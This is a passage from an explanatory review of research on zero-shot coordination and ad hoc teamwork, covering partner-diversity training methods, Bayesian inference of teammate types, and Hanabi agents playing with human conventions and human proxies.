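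*PopGen* (2026) reports the same problem. Most of the partners produced by self-play and Fictitious Co-Play focused on fetching onions, and agents trained by these methods earned no reward with their worst test partners in two of the games, including Overcooked.

### Rewarding partners for being different

Some methods therefore give the population a bonus for variety. TrajeDi, short for trajectory diversity, compares trajectories, the complete courses of play that different partners produce. It trains the population and its best response together. Powell, Yu and Tokekar (2026), in *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings*, write the quantity it maximises as

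J(BR) + α JSD(π₁, …, πₙ) + the sum over i of [ XP(BR, πᵢ) + J(πᵢ) ]

The J and XP terms reward the agents for playing well, and α sets the weight of the JSD term, which rewards variety. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the entropy of the population's average behaviour minus the average entropy of its members. It is high when each member plays predictably but differently from the others.

Suppose a partner's only choice is whether to walk clockwise or anticlockwise. If one partner always goes clockwise and another always goes anticlockwise, their average is an even split, with an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69. Each partner's own entropy is 0, so the divergence is 0.69. If both partners choose by tossing a coin, the average is the same but each partner's own entropy is also 0.69, so the divergence is 0.

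*Maximum Entropy Population-Based Training for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2021), or MEP, rewards the entropy of the average policy, which takes less computation. Because this also rewards randomness, both pairs in the example would receive the same bonus of 0.69, although only the first contains two conventions.

Neither measure accounts for whether a difference matters to a teammate. *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) notes that TrajeDi encourages variety in the agents' joint actions rather than in the behaviour that results. Two cooks who take different routes to the same pot can count as different, even if the same teammate would suit both.

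### Partners who sabotage strangers

BRDiv, LIPO and ADVERSITY, all published in 2023, measure variety among partners by their scores. They look for partners that score well with their own teammates (high self-play return) but badly with each other's (low cross-play return). Taking a different route no longer counts as variety unless it affects the score. But this objective also rewards partners that sabotage the game when they detect an unfamiliar teammate.

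Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) study this with a small game in *ROTATE*. In each of up to five rounds, two players each choose H, T or S (sabotage), and both receive the payoff in the table. They see each other's past choices, and the game ends immediately if either chooses S.

| | H | T | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| T | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| S | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose the population already contains a partner who always plays T, and the designer wants to add a different one. A partner who always plays H earns 5 with a teammate who does the same and 0 with the T player, a gap of 5. A saboteur also starts with H but switches to S if the other player doesn't choose H. It still earns 5 with its own teammate, but with the T player it gets 0 in the first round and −1 in the next, so the gap is 6. A method that maximises the gap selects the saboteur, although both partners follow the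 same convention.

The saboteur is a much worse practice partner than the steady one. A learner who starts with T against the steady partner can notice the mismatch, switch to H and earn 4. Against the saboteur, the same learner ends with −1 whatever it does next, so adapting doesn't improve its score. In Hanabi, partners trained for low cross-play scores have played cards even when their information showed that the cards would fail.

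*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) presents a method called CoMeDi, which tries to prevent this with mixed play. A game starts with a stranger and switches to the partner's own teammate at a random point, and training rewards the partner for doing well after the switch. Suppose the switch comes after the first round in the example. The steady partner then earns 4 and the saboteur −1. If β is the weight on mixed play, their totals are

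steady partner: 5 − 0 + 4β

saboteur: 5 − (−1) − β

The steady partner scores higher when β is above 0.2. At β = 1, a value the CoMeDi experiments used, it wins 9 to 5.

ADVERSITY, a method designed for Hanabi, uses off-belief learning. This trains an agent to treat its partner's past moves as random, so the agent can't easily use them to recognise a stranger and has less opportunity to sabotage one.

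### How many partners are enough?

L-BRDiv, an extension of BRDiv, searches for a minimum coverage set, the smallest set of policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. In a single round of the game above, a partner may choose H, T and S with any probabilities, so there are infinitely many possible partners. But H is a best response to any partner who chooses H at least as often as T, and T is a best response to all the others. The minimum coverage set is H and T, so an agent only needs practice partners that teach it these two responses.

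L-BRDiv searches for such a set by solving a constrained optimisation problem. It maximises how well each partner does with its own best response, while requiring every mismatched pair to do worse by at least a fixed margin. Lowering a pair's cross-play score beyond that margin brings no further benefit, so there is less incentive for sabotage. In reported tests, L-BRDiv produced more robust agents than earlier methods and had fewer settings to tune. In a large game, however, nobody knows how many policies the set should contain.

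### Creating partners while the agent learns

A designer who builds the whole population in advance can't know which partners the agent will find difficult. COLE therefore keeps adding to the population during training. It measures how well the members work together, gives more weight to those that the others find hard to work with, and trains the next agent as a best response to that mixture. But COLE still finds new members by maximising the score, and *JaxAHT* suggests that this limits their variety.

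ROTATE instead trains new partners to expose the agent's weaknesses. It measures them by regret, the difference between the best score anyone could get with a partner and the score the agent gets:

regret(π_e, ρ) = J(BR(ρ), ρ) − J(π_e, ρ)

If the best response to a partner would score 100 and the agent scores 40 with that partner, the agent's regret is 60. ROTATE trains a partner with which the agent has high regret, adds it to the population, trains the agent with the whole population, and repeats. Keeping the earlier partners stops the agent from forgetting how to work with them.

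Training partners only to maximize regret can still produce saboteurs, so Wang and colleagues also reward the partner for doing well with its best response. Applying this reward only from the start of the game would not rule out the saboteur in the H and T game, because it earns the full 5 with its own teammate. ROTATE therefore also applies the reward from situations that arise when the partner plays with the learning agent. After a mismatch in the first round, no agent can earn more than −1 with the saboteur, but an agent can still earn 4 with the steady partner.

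Wang and colleagues checked all 341 situations in which that game can still continue. When they maximised regret only from the start, the partner was almost certain to choose S in more than a third of them. ROTATE's partner almost never chose it.

ROTATE was also tested in the five Overcooked kitchens and in Level-Based Foraging, where two agents collect apples on a grid. Each task had between 9 and 13 unfamiliar test partners, some trained and some with hand-written rules. ROTATE had the highest average score on five of the six tasks. The exception was Asymmetric Advantages, where each cook can make soup alone. A method that trained with partners who tried to minimise the score did best there, but it did worst in Forced Coordination and the foraging game, where the agents have to cooperate. The most cooperative training partners weren't always the best. In Counter Circuit, the agent did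 best with strangers when ROTATE put a moderate weight on the training partners' competence.

ROTATE takes a lot of computation because it trains each new partner and its best response from scratch. Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Partner Design Enables Robust Ad-hoc Teamwork*, avoid this by making partners without training them. Each partner mixes the agent's own current policy with random behaviour that favours certain actions. The method then selects partners with whom the agent's results vary a lot, because it can learn most from them. For example, if the agent succeeds with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and highest, at 0.25, when it succeeds half the time.

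Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that their method outperformed other methods in Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging, including some that train with a population of partners. People who played with its agents scored higher and found them more adaptive and less frustrating. The method can also choose new kitchens along with new partners. But its partners are built from the agent's own policy and random behaviour, so they may not use a complex convention that the agent hasn't learned.

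### Will a new partner resemble the training partners?

The trials with people are the best evidence that generated partners can be varied enough, at least in small Overcooked kitchens. In CoMeDi's own Overcooked study, its agent was the only one to score significantly higher with people than an expert human partner did, though only narrowly (p = 0.045). *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* also found that people followed several conventions. The convention that ordinary self-play would learn worked well in only half of the situations where the conventions differed.

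Tests with artificial partners are weaker evidence, because these partners may be produced in much the same way as the training partners. In the ROTATE experiments, Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with test partners that had learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, as its own training partners had.

The same caution applies to an experiment by Powell and colleagues, which varied the rewards that the partners learned from. Programs that learn Overcooked often receive small extra rewards for useful steps, such as picking up a dish, and different developers may weight these steps differently. Powell and colleagues chose ten sets of weights for six such rewards, trained a TrajeDi population with each, and let the ten best-response agents vote on every action. The test partners had learned with other, randomly chosen weights. In one kitchen, a single TrajeDi agent scored 20.6 with these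 partners. Ten voting agents scored 67.4 when they were all trained with the standard weights, and 131.4 when their weights were spread evenly over the possible range. Voting therefore accounted for much of the gain, but varying the weights almost doubled the score. The test partners still valued the same six things, so the result doesn't show how the agents would do with a partner who wants something else, such as tomato soup.

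Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method may produce poor partners if the reward doesn't reflect how people approach a task. They also expect more complex games to need unrealistically large populations. Even the 120 ways of matching five colour hints to five card positions in Hanabi would be hard to cover. If each self-play run were equally likely to learn any of these codes, the chance that 32 runs would all miss a particular one would be (119/120)³², or about 77%. A 95% chance of including it would require about 360 runs, and these codes are only a small part of how people play Hanabi.

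## How can an agent work out what kind of partner it has?

An agent that has practised with many partners still has to work out, within a few minutes of play, which of them a new partner resembles. This is the main problem in ad hoc teamwork.

### From impromptu teams to a research field

In 1996, Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz studied an early case in which an experienced agent had to teach a novice partner a repeated joint task. In *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, Bowling and McCracken (2005) considered a robot footballer that joins a team of strangers, each with its own skills and strategies, and has a different playbook from theirs. They tested an adaptive technique and a predictive one. The player evaluated each of its plays over many games and predicted which roles its teammates would take.

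Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, turned such cases into a general challenge: build an agent that can cooperate with many types of teammates without coordinating beforehand. They also proposed a way to compare two candidates, given a pool of possible teammates and a set of tasks:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team from the pool whose expected score on that task reaches a set minimum.
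3. Remove one member at random, put the first candidate in the empty place and record the team's score.
4. Put the second candidate in the same place and record the score again.

After many repetitions, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. Because the procedure scores the whole team, a candidate gains nothing by taking over work that its teammates do better. The minimum in step 2 excludes teams too weak for a newcomer to rescue. The result holds only for the chosen pool and tasks, so using a different pool could change which candidate wins.

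According to *Making Friends in the Dark* (Ribeiro, Martinho and colleagues, 2023), the first solutions assumed that the agent already knew its task and how its teammates behaved, so it only had to plan a good response. Later work dropped these assumptions, and Francisco Melo and Alberto Sardinha divided the problem into identifying the task, identifying the teammates and planning.

Samuel Barrett, Peter Stone and Sarit Kraus ran a large early experiment in the pursuit game, where a team of predators must surround a prey on a grid. The ad hoc agent took the place of one predator. In 2015, Barrett and Stone moved to simulated robot football. Their agent learned a separate policy for each team it had played with, then chose among them when it joined a new team.

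In *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (2022), Reuth Mirsky and colleagues define ad hoc teamwork in a way that allows teammates to have their own goals alongside the common task.

### Bayes' rule over teammate types

The oldest method of recognising a partner starts with a list of teammate types. Each type θ is a complete hypothesis about the partner's policy, so it gives a probability π_θ(a | h) to every action a after any history h. The agent starts with a belief b(θ) in each type. When the partner acts, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

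b_new(θ) = b(θ) × π_θ(a | h) / [ the sum of b(θ′) × π_θ′(a | h) over all types θ′ ]

Suppose an Overcooked partner is either a "cook", who fetches an onion 80% of the time and a dish 20% of the time, or a "server", who fetches an onion 30% of the time and a dish 70% of the time. The agent considers both equally likely at first, then sees the partner fetch two onions and a dish.

| Partner fetches | Probability if a cook | Probability if a server | Belief in "cook" afterwards |
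|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 0.50 |
| Onion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.73 |
| Onion | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.88 |
| Dish | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

The first update is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.73. The dish is evidence against "cook", but it doesn't outweigh the evidence from the two onions.

An agent can work out what kind of partner it has without seeing the partner act. In ATPO, a method by Ribeiro and colleagues, the agent updates its beliefs from its own partial observations, such as seeing that an onion has disappeared from a counter while the partner was out of sight. The agent keeps a list of hypotheses, each combining a task with a way the teammates might behave, and multiplies its belief in each one by the probability of the latest observation under that hypothesis. This lets it identify the task and the teammates together. Ribeiro and colleagues tested ATPO on 70 problems from 11 domains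 and found that it could assist unknown teams in unknown tasks.

### Acting on an uncertain belief

Suppose the agent's score depends on its own job and the partner's type as follows.

| Agent's job | Partner is a cook | Partner is a server |
|---|---|---|
| Serve | 10 | 2 |
| Fetch onions | 2 | 10 |
| Do some of each | 7 | 7 |

At even odds, serving and fetching onions are each worth 6 on average, but doing some of each earns 7, so the agent should do that. Serving becomes the better choice once the agent's belief that its partner is a "cook" passes 0.625. Serving is worth about 7.8 after the first onion and about 7.4 after all three observations.

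Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, which Stefano Albrecht and Subramanian Ramamoorthy proposed in 2013, extends this calculation to the rest of the game. The value of an action a₁ after history h is

Q(a₁ | h) = E[ R + γ × the highest Q(a′ | h′) over the agent's next actions a′ ]

where R is the reward, γ the discount factor and h′ the history after both players have acted. To calculate the average, the agent draws a type from its current belief, an action from that type's policy and a next state from the rules of the task. Since h′ includes the partner's action, the calculation takes into account how the agent's belief will change. It can therefore favour an action that earns little but reveals the partner's type. At even odds, the agent earns 7 by doing some of each job, but it would earn 10 if it knew the type, so it could give up as much as 3 points to find out.

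Planning this way quickly takes too much computation, because the number of possible histories grows with every step. PLASTIC, developed by Barrett and colleagues, prepares a policy for each type in advance and, in the version for robot football, uses the policy for the most likely type. ATPO also solves each hypothesis separately, then mixes the solutions in proportion to the probability of each hypothesis, so the computation grows only linearly with the number of hypotheses.

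But neither shortcut would find the third job in the table, doing some of each, because it isn't the best response to either type. With a belief of 0.67, an agent that mixed the two best responses would serve 67% of the time and fetch onions the rest, averaging about 6.5. It would do better to serve every time, or even to take the third job.

### When the true partner is not on the list

Bayes' rule divides belief among the listed types, even if all of them are wrong. Suppose the partner is neither a cook nor a server and simply alternates between onions and dishes. Each onion-dish pair has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 under "cook" and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 under "server". After 40 actions, the agent is more than 99% sure that its partner is a server, because "server" fits the actions better than "cook", though both are wrong.

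The agent could notice the mistake by checking how well the type it favours predicts the partner's actions. A server would fetch about 12 onions in 40 actions, but this partner has fetched 20, which is nearly three standard deviations more. The agent could then go back to doing some of each job.

A partner who changes strategy causes a similar problem. If a partner fetches 20 onions in a row and then only dishes, an agent that uses Bayes' rule needs to see 16 dishes before it considers "server" more likely than "cook". Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration*, address this with a rule called fixed share, which has two steps:

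v(θ) = w(θ) × π_θ(a | h)^η / [ the sum of the same product over all types ]

w_new(θ) = (1 − α) × v(θ) + α/K

Here w is the weight on each of K types, η sets how fast the agent learns, and α is a small number. With η = 1, the first line is Bayes' rule. The second line takes a little weight from every type and divides it equally among them, so no type's weight falls below α/K. With α = 0.05, the agent in the example needs only three dishes to change its mind.

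Li and colleagues learned partner types from recorded games instead of writing them by hand. They trained a network to predict the players' next actions and grouped similar behaviour into clusters. When they replaced the partner halfway through a game, a version without the clustering step stayed committed to the first partner's strategy, and its score dropped.

In Li and colleagues' modified Overcooked, the full method averaged 431 points with unfamiliar artificial partners, compared with 195 for a single best response to a population. But in the Forced Coordination kitchen, it scored 28 and the best response scored 70. Li and colleagues suspect that a method built to adapt to a wide range of partners, including uncooperative ones, does worse when the kitchen requires a strict division of work. In their study with 119 people, teams scored significantly higher with this agent than with either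 of two alternatives.

### Learning to describe a partner

A learned representation can replace the list of types. LIAM, which Georgios Papoudakis, Filippos Christianos and Stefano Albrecht published in 2021, trains two networks together, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses the ego agent's own observations and actions so far into a short list of numbers, z. The decoder uses only z to predict what the teammates are seeing and doing. It can only succeed if z contains useful information about them, so the encoder learns to include that information. The policy takes z as an extra input. After training, the agent no longer needs the decoder or access to its teammates' observations.

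The benefit depends on how easily the agent can already tell what its teammate wants. In *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) tested a similar component, which predicts the teammate's actions, in a foraging game with apples, oranges and plums. Players may want different fruits, and some fruits take two players to collect, so an agent has to know whether its teammate wants the same one. When the agent received a nearly exact cue about its teammate's goals, the component raised the average return by 5.5%. The gain was 95.2% with a very noisy cue and 142.6% with no cue. The component made no noticeable difference in a simpler game, where the teammate's goals were easier to infer from its movements.

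Their simpler game also shows how an agent can lose reward by assuming that every teammate is a potential partner. Two players could earn a full reward by meeting on a corner that both wanted, or a player could earn 0.2 alone in the centre. When the players had no goal in common, the centre was the right choice, but an ordinary reinforcement learner chose it less than 30% of the time.

LIAM learns to describe the partner from what happens during play, but its prediction task doesn't reward actions that would reveal more. MeLIBA, which Luisa Zintgraf and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses meta-learning to train the agent to take such actions. The agent trains with many different partners to maximise its total reward over each whole interaction. It can therefore learn to make an early move that loses points but reveals the partner's strategy, if that knowledge helps it gain more points later.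 MeLIBA represents the partner in two parts, one for lasting characteristics and one for what changes during play. It also gives the policy a measure of uncertainty about the partner, so the agent can act differently while it is still unsure.

### Why an agent may stop adapting

Training with many partners doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn to tell them apart. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Ni, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a 16-round signalling game. In each round, Alice sees a number from 1 to 4 and sends Bob one of four letters. Bob gains a point for guessing the number correctly, loses one for guessing wrongly, and gets nothing for declining to guess. He then learns the number, whether or not he guessed.

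If Alice uses a different letter for each number, Bob can score at least 13 by declining the first time he sees each of three letters, after which he knows the whole code. But as Ni and colleagues added more Alices to the training population, the agent they trained as Bob learned to adapt less in this way and moved towards one compromise policy for all of them.

Their solution is to train several specialists. They first measure how similar two pairs of training partners, π and ρ, are by comparing cross-play with self-play:

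similarity = 2 × XP(π, ρ) / [ J(π₁, π₂) + J(ρ₁, ρ₂) ]

If two pairs each score 100 on their own and average 90 after swapping partners, their similarity is 0.9. An algorithm groups similar partners, and each group gets its own specialist, which is a best response to that group. During play, a general network trained on all the groups predicts the new partner's next high-level step, such as picking up an onion. Other networks each predict the same step as if the partner belonged to one particular group. The agent uses the specialist for the group whose predictions are closest to the general network's. It starts with a random specialist because it has nothing to judge by yet.

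With ten training partners, this method matched or beat a single best response in six of seven fully visible Overcooked kitchens, and in all seven when the agent could see only part of the kitchen. Its advantage in the Counter Circuit kitchen grew as the population increased from 5 to 75. The test partners had different reward weights from the training partners but had the same kind of training, so the results don't show how well the groups would fit people.

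Chan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *PADiff* to keep several ways of cooperating within one policy. They argue that reinforcement learning tends to settle on a single behaviour even when several are reasonable, as when a footballer could shoot or pass to either of two teammates. PADiff uses a diffusion model, which starts with a random action and refines it step by step, and can represent several quite different good actions. During training, the network also has to predict the team's future reward and a future state of the game. Removing either prediction lowered the scores considerably, which suggests that the agent has to choose the option that suits its teammate, as well as having several available. They report an average gain of 35.25% over other methods in three games, although the same procedure generated both the training and test teammates.

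### Can an agent learn this without a partner model?

An agent with a memory might learn to recognise partners without a separate component, because doing so earns more reward. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), Ruaridh Mon-Williams, Max Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to play Overcooked with partners of different abilities. The networks were not trained to predict or describe their partners, but their internal states came to represent what the current partner was good at, and the agents adapted quickly to new partners. A structured representation of this kind emerged when the agent could influence which tasks its partner did, and so could use knowledge of the partner's strengths to assign the work.

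Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) got much worse results with another approach, in-context reinforcement learning, in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*. In this approach, a network receives a record of past play as input and is supposed to improve as the record grows, without any change to its weights. They tested two such methods in OvercookedV2. Algorithm Distillation (AD) learns to continue the records of agents that were still learning, while the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) learns to predict the best action in a situation, given some record of play. They also tested AMAGO, which they trained on the same recordings to maximise reward directly.

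The recordings contained about 150 million steps of play with 80 teammates trained by reinforcement learning. The test teammates followed hand-written rules, and each played 100 episodes with the agent. The table shows average returns, including those of an agent that acted at random.

| Test | AD | DPT | AMAGO | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
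| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Scores varied widely between the familiar kitchens, which the averages don't show. AD and DPT beat random play in five of the six, often narrowly, but scored −7.9 and −15.9 in the sixth, where random play scored 0. OvercookedV2 deducts points for wrong deliveries, so an agent that delivers nothing can outscore one that delivers the wrong soup.

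The scores hardly improved over the 100 episodes. Giving the agents longer records, larger networks or direct information about the teammate's actions didn't reliably change this. Jing and colleagues conclude that the agents were following a fixed, average policy instead of working out who their partner was.

However, some of the tests could hardly have shown adaptation. In four of the familiar kitchens, the most independent teammates earned 40 with AD or DPT and between 35 and 40 with a random agent, so they were doing nearly all the work themselves. The least independent teammates earned nothing there with AD or DPT. A flat score here is weak evidence about whether the agent recognised its partner. The results in the new kitchens are stronger evidence of a failure, because AD and AMAGO scored well below random play.

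### When the partner is out of sight

In a large kitchen, an agent may lose sight of its partner for long periods. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) trains agents to keep separate beliefs about where a hidden partner is and what it is likely to do. The training target for the location belief combines the partner's true position with all the places it could have reached since the agent last saw it. After a long enough absence, every place counts as reachable, but the target still gives extra weight to the true position. The behavioural belief covers the partner's next few actions and its longer-term habits. The true positions and actions are available only during training.

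The method, called PIP, was tested in a burrito-making game where each agent sees only a 7-by-7 window around itself. In the open kitchen, PIP scored 249.0 with unfamiliar partners, and the strongest competing method scored 165.5. PIP scored 181.6 without its two beliefs, 211.0 with only the behavioural belief and 213.2 with only the location belief, so each belief contributed something the other didn't. In the forced-coordination kitchen, PIP's lead of 25.4 to 24.0 was too small to mean much.

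Yang and colleagues also switched off the beliefs in a trained agent, which lowered the score most with partners that were out of sight most often. The effect on the agent's actions was small while the partner was visible, grew after it disappeared, and shrank once the last sighting was too old to be useful. In a separate trial, 66 people each played with three agents. They scored highest with PIP and most often ranked it the easiest to work with.

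### Teams that change

With more than one teammate, the agent also has to cope with people or robots joining and leaving. Researchers call this open ad hoc teamwork. An ordinary network expects a fixed number of inputs, so it can't simply accept a fourth teammate after training with three. Arrasy Rahman and colleagues' graph-based policy learning (2021) avoids this by treating each agent as a point in a graph and each pair as a link. It estimates the value of everyone's actions together as

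Q(a₁, …, aₙ) = [ the sum of q(aⱼ) over all agents j ] + [ the sum of q(aⱼ, aₖ) over all pairs j, k ]

The same networks calculate the terms for every agent and every pair, using each agent's inferred type. A team of three has three individual terms and three pair terms, and a team of five has five individual terms and ten pair terms. The program adds a teammate's terms when that teammate arrives and removes them when it leaves. Another network predicts how likely each teammate is to take each action. The ego agent averages Q over these predictions and chooses the action with the highest average.

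The formula assumes that the value of teamwork comes from individuals and pairs, so it can only approximate tasks such as surrounding prey, where three predators may achieve nothing until a fourth arrives.

A designer may also control several agents in the same team. A company might send three of its robots to join two from another company. *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2024), by Caroline Wang, Arrasy Rahman and colleagues, formalizes this problem. The designer controls N of the team's members, and N can vary. The problem is ordinary ad hoc teamwork when N is 1 and ordinary cooperative learning when N equals the team's size.

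When a team needs several ad hoc agents, training one good agent and using copies of it may not work. If a kitchen needs one more person to fetch dishes, two copies may both go, leaving nobody to watch the pot. The controlled agents have to coordinate with each other while adapting to the strangers. Wang, Rahman and colleagues trained the controlled agents together in teams with different numbers of uncontrolled members, using an encoder and decoder similar to LIAM's to represent everyone else. In a predator-prey game and several StarCraft battles, these agents got higher rewards than those trained with the comparison methods and generalized better to unfamiliar teammates.

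## How well do agents play Hanabi with people?

Most of the Hanabi scores so far come from agents playing with other agents. People are harder to play with because experienced players infer much more from a hint than its literal meaning, and an outsider doesn't know how they interpret it.

### How regular players read a hint

Many players on the website hanab.live follow the H-group conventions, which the players have written down and published. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues describe them as a collection of techniques that players learn, combine and adapt, not a single strategy. Two ideas come first. A player's "chop" is the rightmost card that no hint has touched, and it is the card they discard when they have to discard something. The "focus" is the one card that a hint is about, even if the hint touches several. Players find the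 focus as follows:

1. If the hint touches exactly one card that had no earlier hint, that card is the focus.
2. If it touches several such cards and one of them is the chop, the chop is the focus.
3. If it touches several such cards but not the chop, the leftmost of them is the focus.

A hint that doesn't touch the chop means the player should play the focus. A hint that does touch the chop can mean either "play this" or "save this from being discarded". To save a 5 or a 2, the partner has to hint its rank, because a colour hint could be mistaken for an instruction to play.

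Suppose a two-player game has just begun. The red 1 is on the table, nobody has discarded anything, and this hand has had no hints:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (chop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card | blue 4 | red 4 | green 3 | yellow 4 | red 2 |

The partner hints red, which identifies the player's second and fifth cards as red. Neither card had been hinted before, and the fifth is the one the player would discard next, so the hint is mainly about the fifth. The hint can't be a warning to keep that card, because the only cards that need saving this early are 5s and 2s, and the partner would have hinted their rank. The player concludes that the fifth card is the red 2 and plays it.

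A literal reader learns only that two cards are red. Two of the nine unplayed red cards are 2s, so if the partner holds no red cards, each hinted card has a 2/9 chance (about 22%) of being a red 2. A cautious literal reader therefore plays neither card and wastes the hint, while a bolder one might play the red 4 and lose a life. Memorising "play the rightmost card" wouldn't help either, because if the fifth card had already received a hint, the same red hint would make the second card the focus.

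### An early trial with people

Hu and colleagues tested their other-play agent with 20 members of a board-game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. Each person played one game with the other-play agent and one with a strong self-play agent, in random order and without being told anything about either. Two people played each shuffled deck, one with each agent, to make the comparison fairer.

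People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games. When a team lost its last life, the cards it had already played still counted towards these averages. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and scored lower on three (p = 0.004). It tended to hint a colour either to save a card or to prepare for a rank hint that would identify the card. Experienced players don't usually do this, but Hu and colleagues found it easy to understand.

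The trial shows that removing arbitrary colour codes helps an agent play with people, as it does with other agents. But the trial was small, and the agent still lost nearly half its games. Its average score was close to the 15.0 or so that Eger, Martens and Córdoba reported in 2017 for a hand-written program designed to play with people, although the two trials had different players.

### Building a substitute for human players

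Trials with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore built four human proxies that any researcher can test an agent against. Two play two-player games and two play three-player games. The team started with 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all played by people who used H-group conventions.

The first step was behaviour cloning, in which a recurrent network learned to predict each player's next move from everything that player had seen and done, with the card colours shuffled during training. The clones made reasonable moves in familiar situations but played badly in unfamiliar ones. When the three-player clones played with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives in about 71% of games.

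The second step improved the clones by reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from human play. Without the penalty, this training could have replaced the human conventions with new ones. The network was trained to minimise

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D

where L is the usual loss of the learning method, IPPO, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clone's policy π_BC and the new policy π_HP:

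D = the sum of π_BC(a | τⁱ) × log[ π_BC(a | τⁱ) / π_HP(a | τⁱ) ] over all actions a

Suppose that in some situation the clone gives a hint 80% of the time and discards 20% of the time. A new policy that does each half the time has a divergence of 0.19. One that gives the hint only 1% of the time has a divergence of 3.19. The penalty is therefore small for slight adjustments but large for abandoning a move that people usually make. The four proxies used values of λ between 0.1 and 0.3.

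In self-play, the two-player proxies averaged 22.55 and 22.97, three to four points more than their clones. The three-player proxies averaged 20.88 and 21.21, about 15 points more than their clones. All four scored 0 in fewer than 0.4% of games.

### Are the proxies like people?

Dizdarević and colleagues checked whether the extra training had kept the human conventions. In one test, a three-player clone averaged 7.19 points with copies of itself but 18.92 with two proxies, so the proxies still understood its hints. An agent trained from the same clone without the penalty averaged 6.93 with two proxies.

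On human moves kept out of training, the two-player proxies' most likely move matched the human one 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for their clones. A perfect match isn't necessary, since several moves may be reasonable in the same position. The human move was among the proxies' top four of 20 possible moves 95% of the time. The proxies also gave hints about as often as people did and had about as much information about the cards they played.

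Finally, the researchers went through one two-player game move by move and found that the proxies followed the conventions in 88% of moves. One mistake involved the focus rule from the example above. A hint touched the chop, making it the focus, but the proxy played a different red card.

In these checks, the proxies resemble the hanab.live recordings, but Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the proxies still need testing in games with people. The recordings may also make human players look more reliable than they are. None of the recorded games scored 0, which suggests that the collection left out games in which the team lost all its lives.

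### Results of the challenge

The proxies are available only through an online service, so developers can't train against them. Dizdarević and colleagues released 3,079 of the human games for training. Each developer registers in advance and gets one evaluation of 1,000 games for each number of players. A team that loses all its lives scores 0.

| Agent playing with the proxies | 2 players, mean | 2 players, median | 3 players, mean | 3 players, median |
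|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 | 12 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 | 6 |
| Other-play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 | 18 |
| Clone improved with the penalty | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 | 16 |
| Self-play (IPPO) | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 | 0 | 14.38 | 18 |
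| Clone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 | 0 |
| *For comparison: proxies together* | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 | 21 |
| *For comparison: best response to a clone of all the data* | 22.59 | 23 | 18.80 | 19 |

Off-belief learning did best in the two-player game without using any human data. It came within two points of what the proxies scored with each other, which suggests that its grounded hints make sense to a partner that follows human conventions. But it had an advantage over some of the other methods, because Dizdarević and colleagues used the fully trained agent from the original work. They trained the other-play agent themselves with a simpler network without memory, and trained only one Fictitious Co-Play agent, using 144 partners from 36 runs.

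Human data helped much more when there was plenty of it. A best response to a clone trained on the small released dataset scored 19.41, while one based on all the recordings scored 22.59. The second agent had an easier test, since the proxies had learned from the same recordings. Still, the best response based on the small dataset scored within two points of off-belief learning.

Comparing a team's median and mean scores gives an estimate of how often it failed completely, since a lost game scores zero. Other-play's two-player median was 19, but its mean was 13.91. If the games it didn't lose averaged 19, it lost about 27% of its games.

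The scores of DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, were split even more sharply. In two-player games, its median score was 0 even when it was given the basic H-group conventions, so it scored 0 in at least half of them. Its mean was 9.91, so it must have averaged nearly 20 in the rest.

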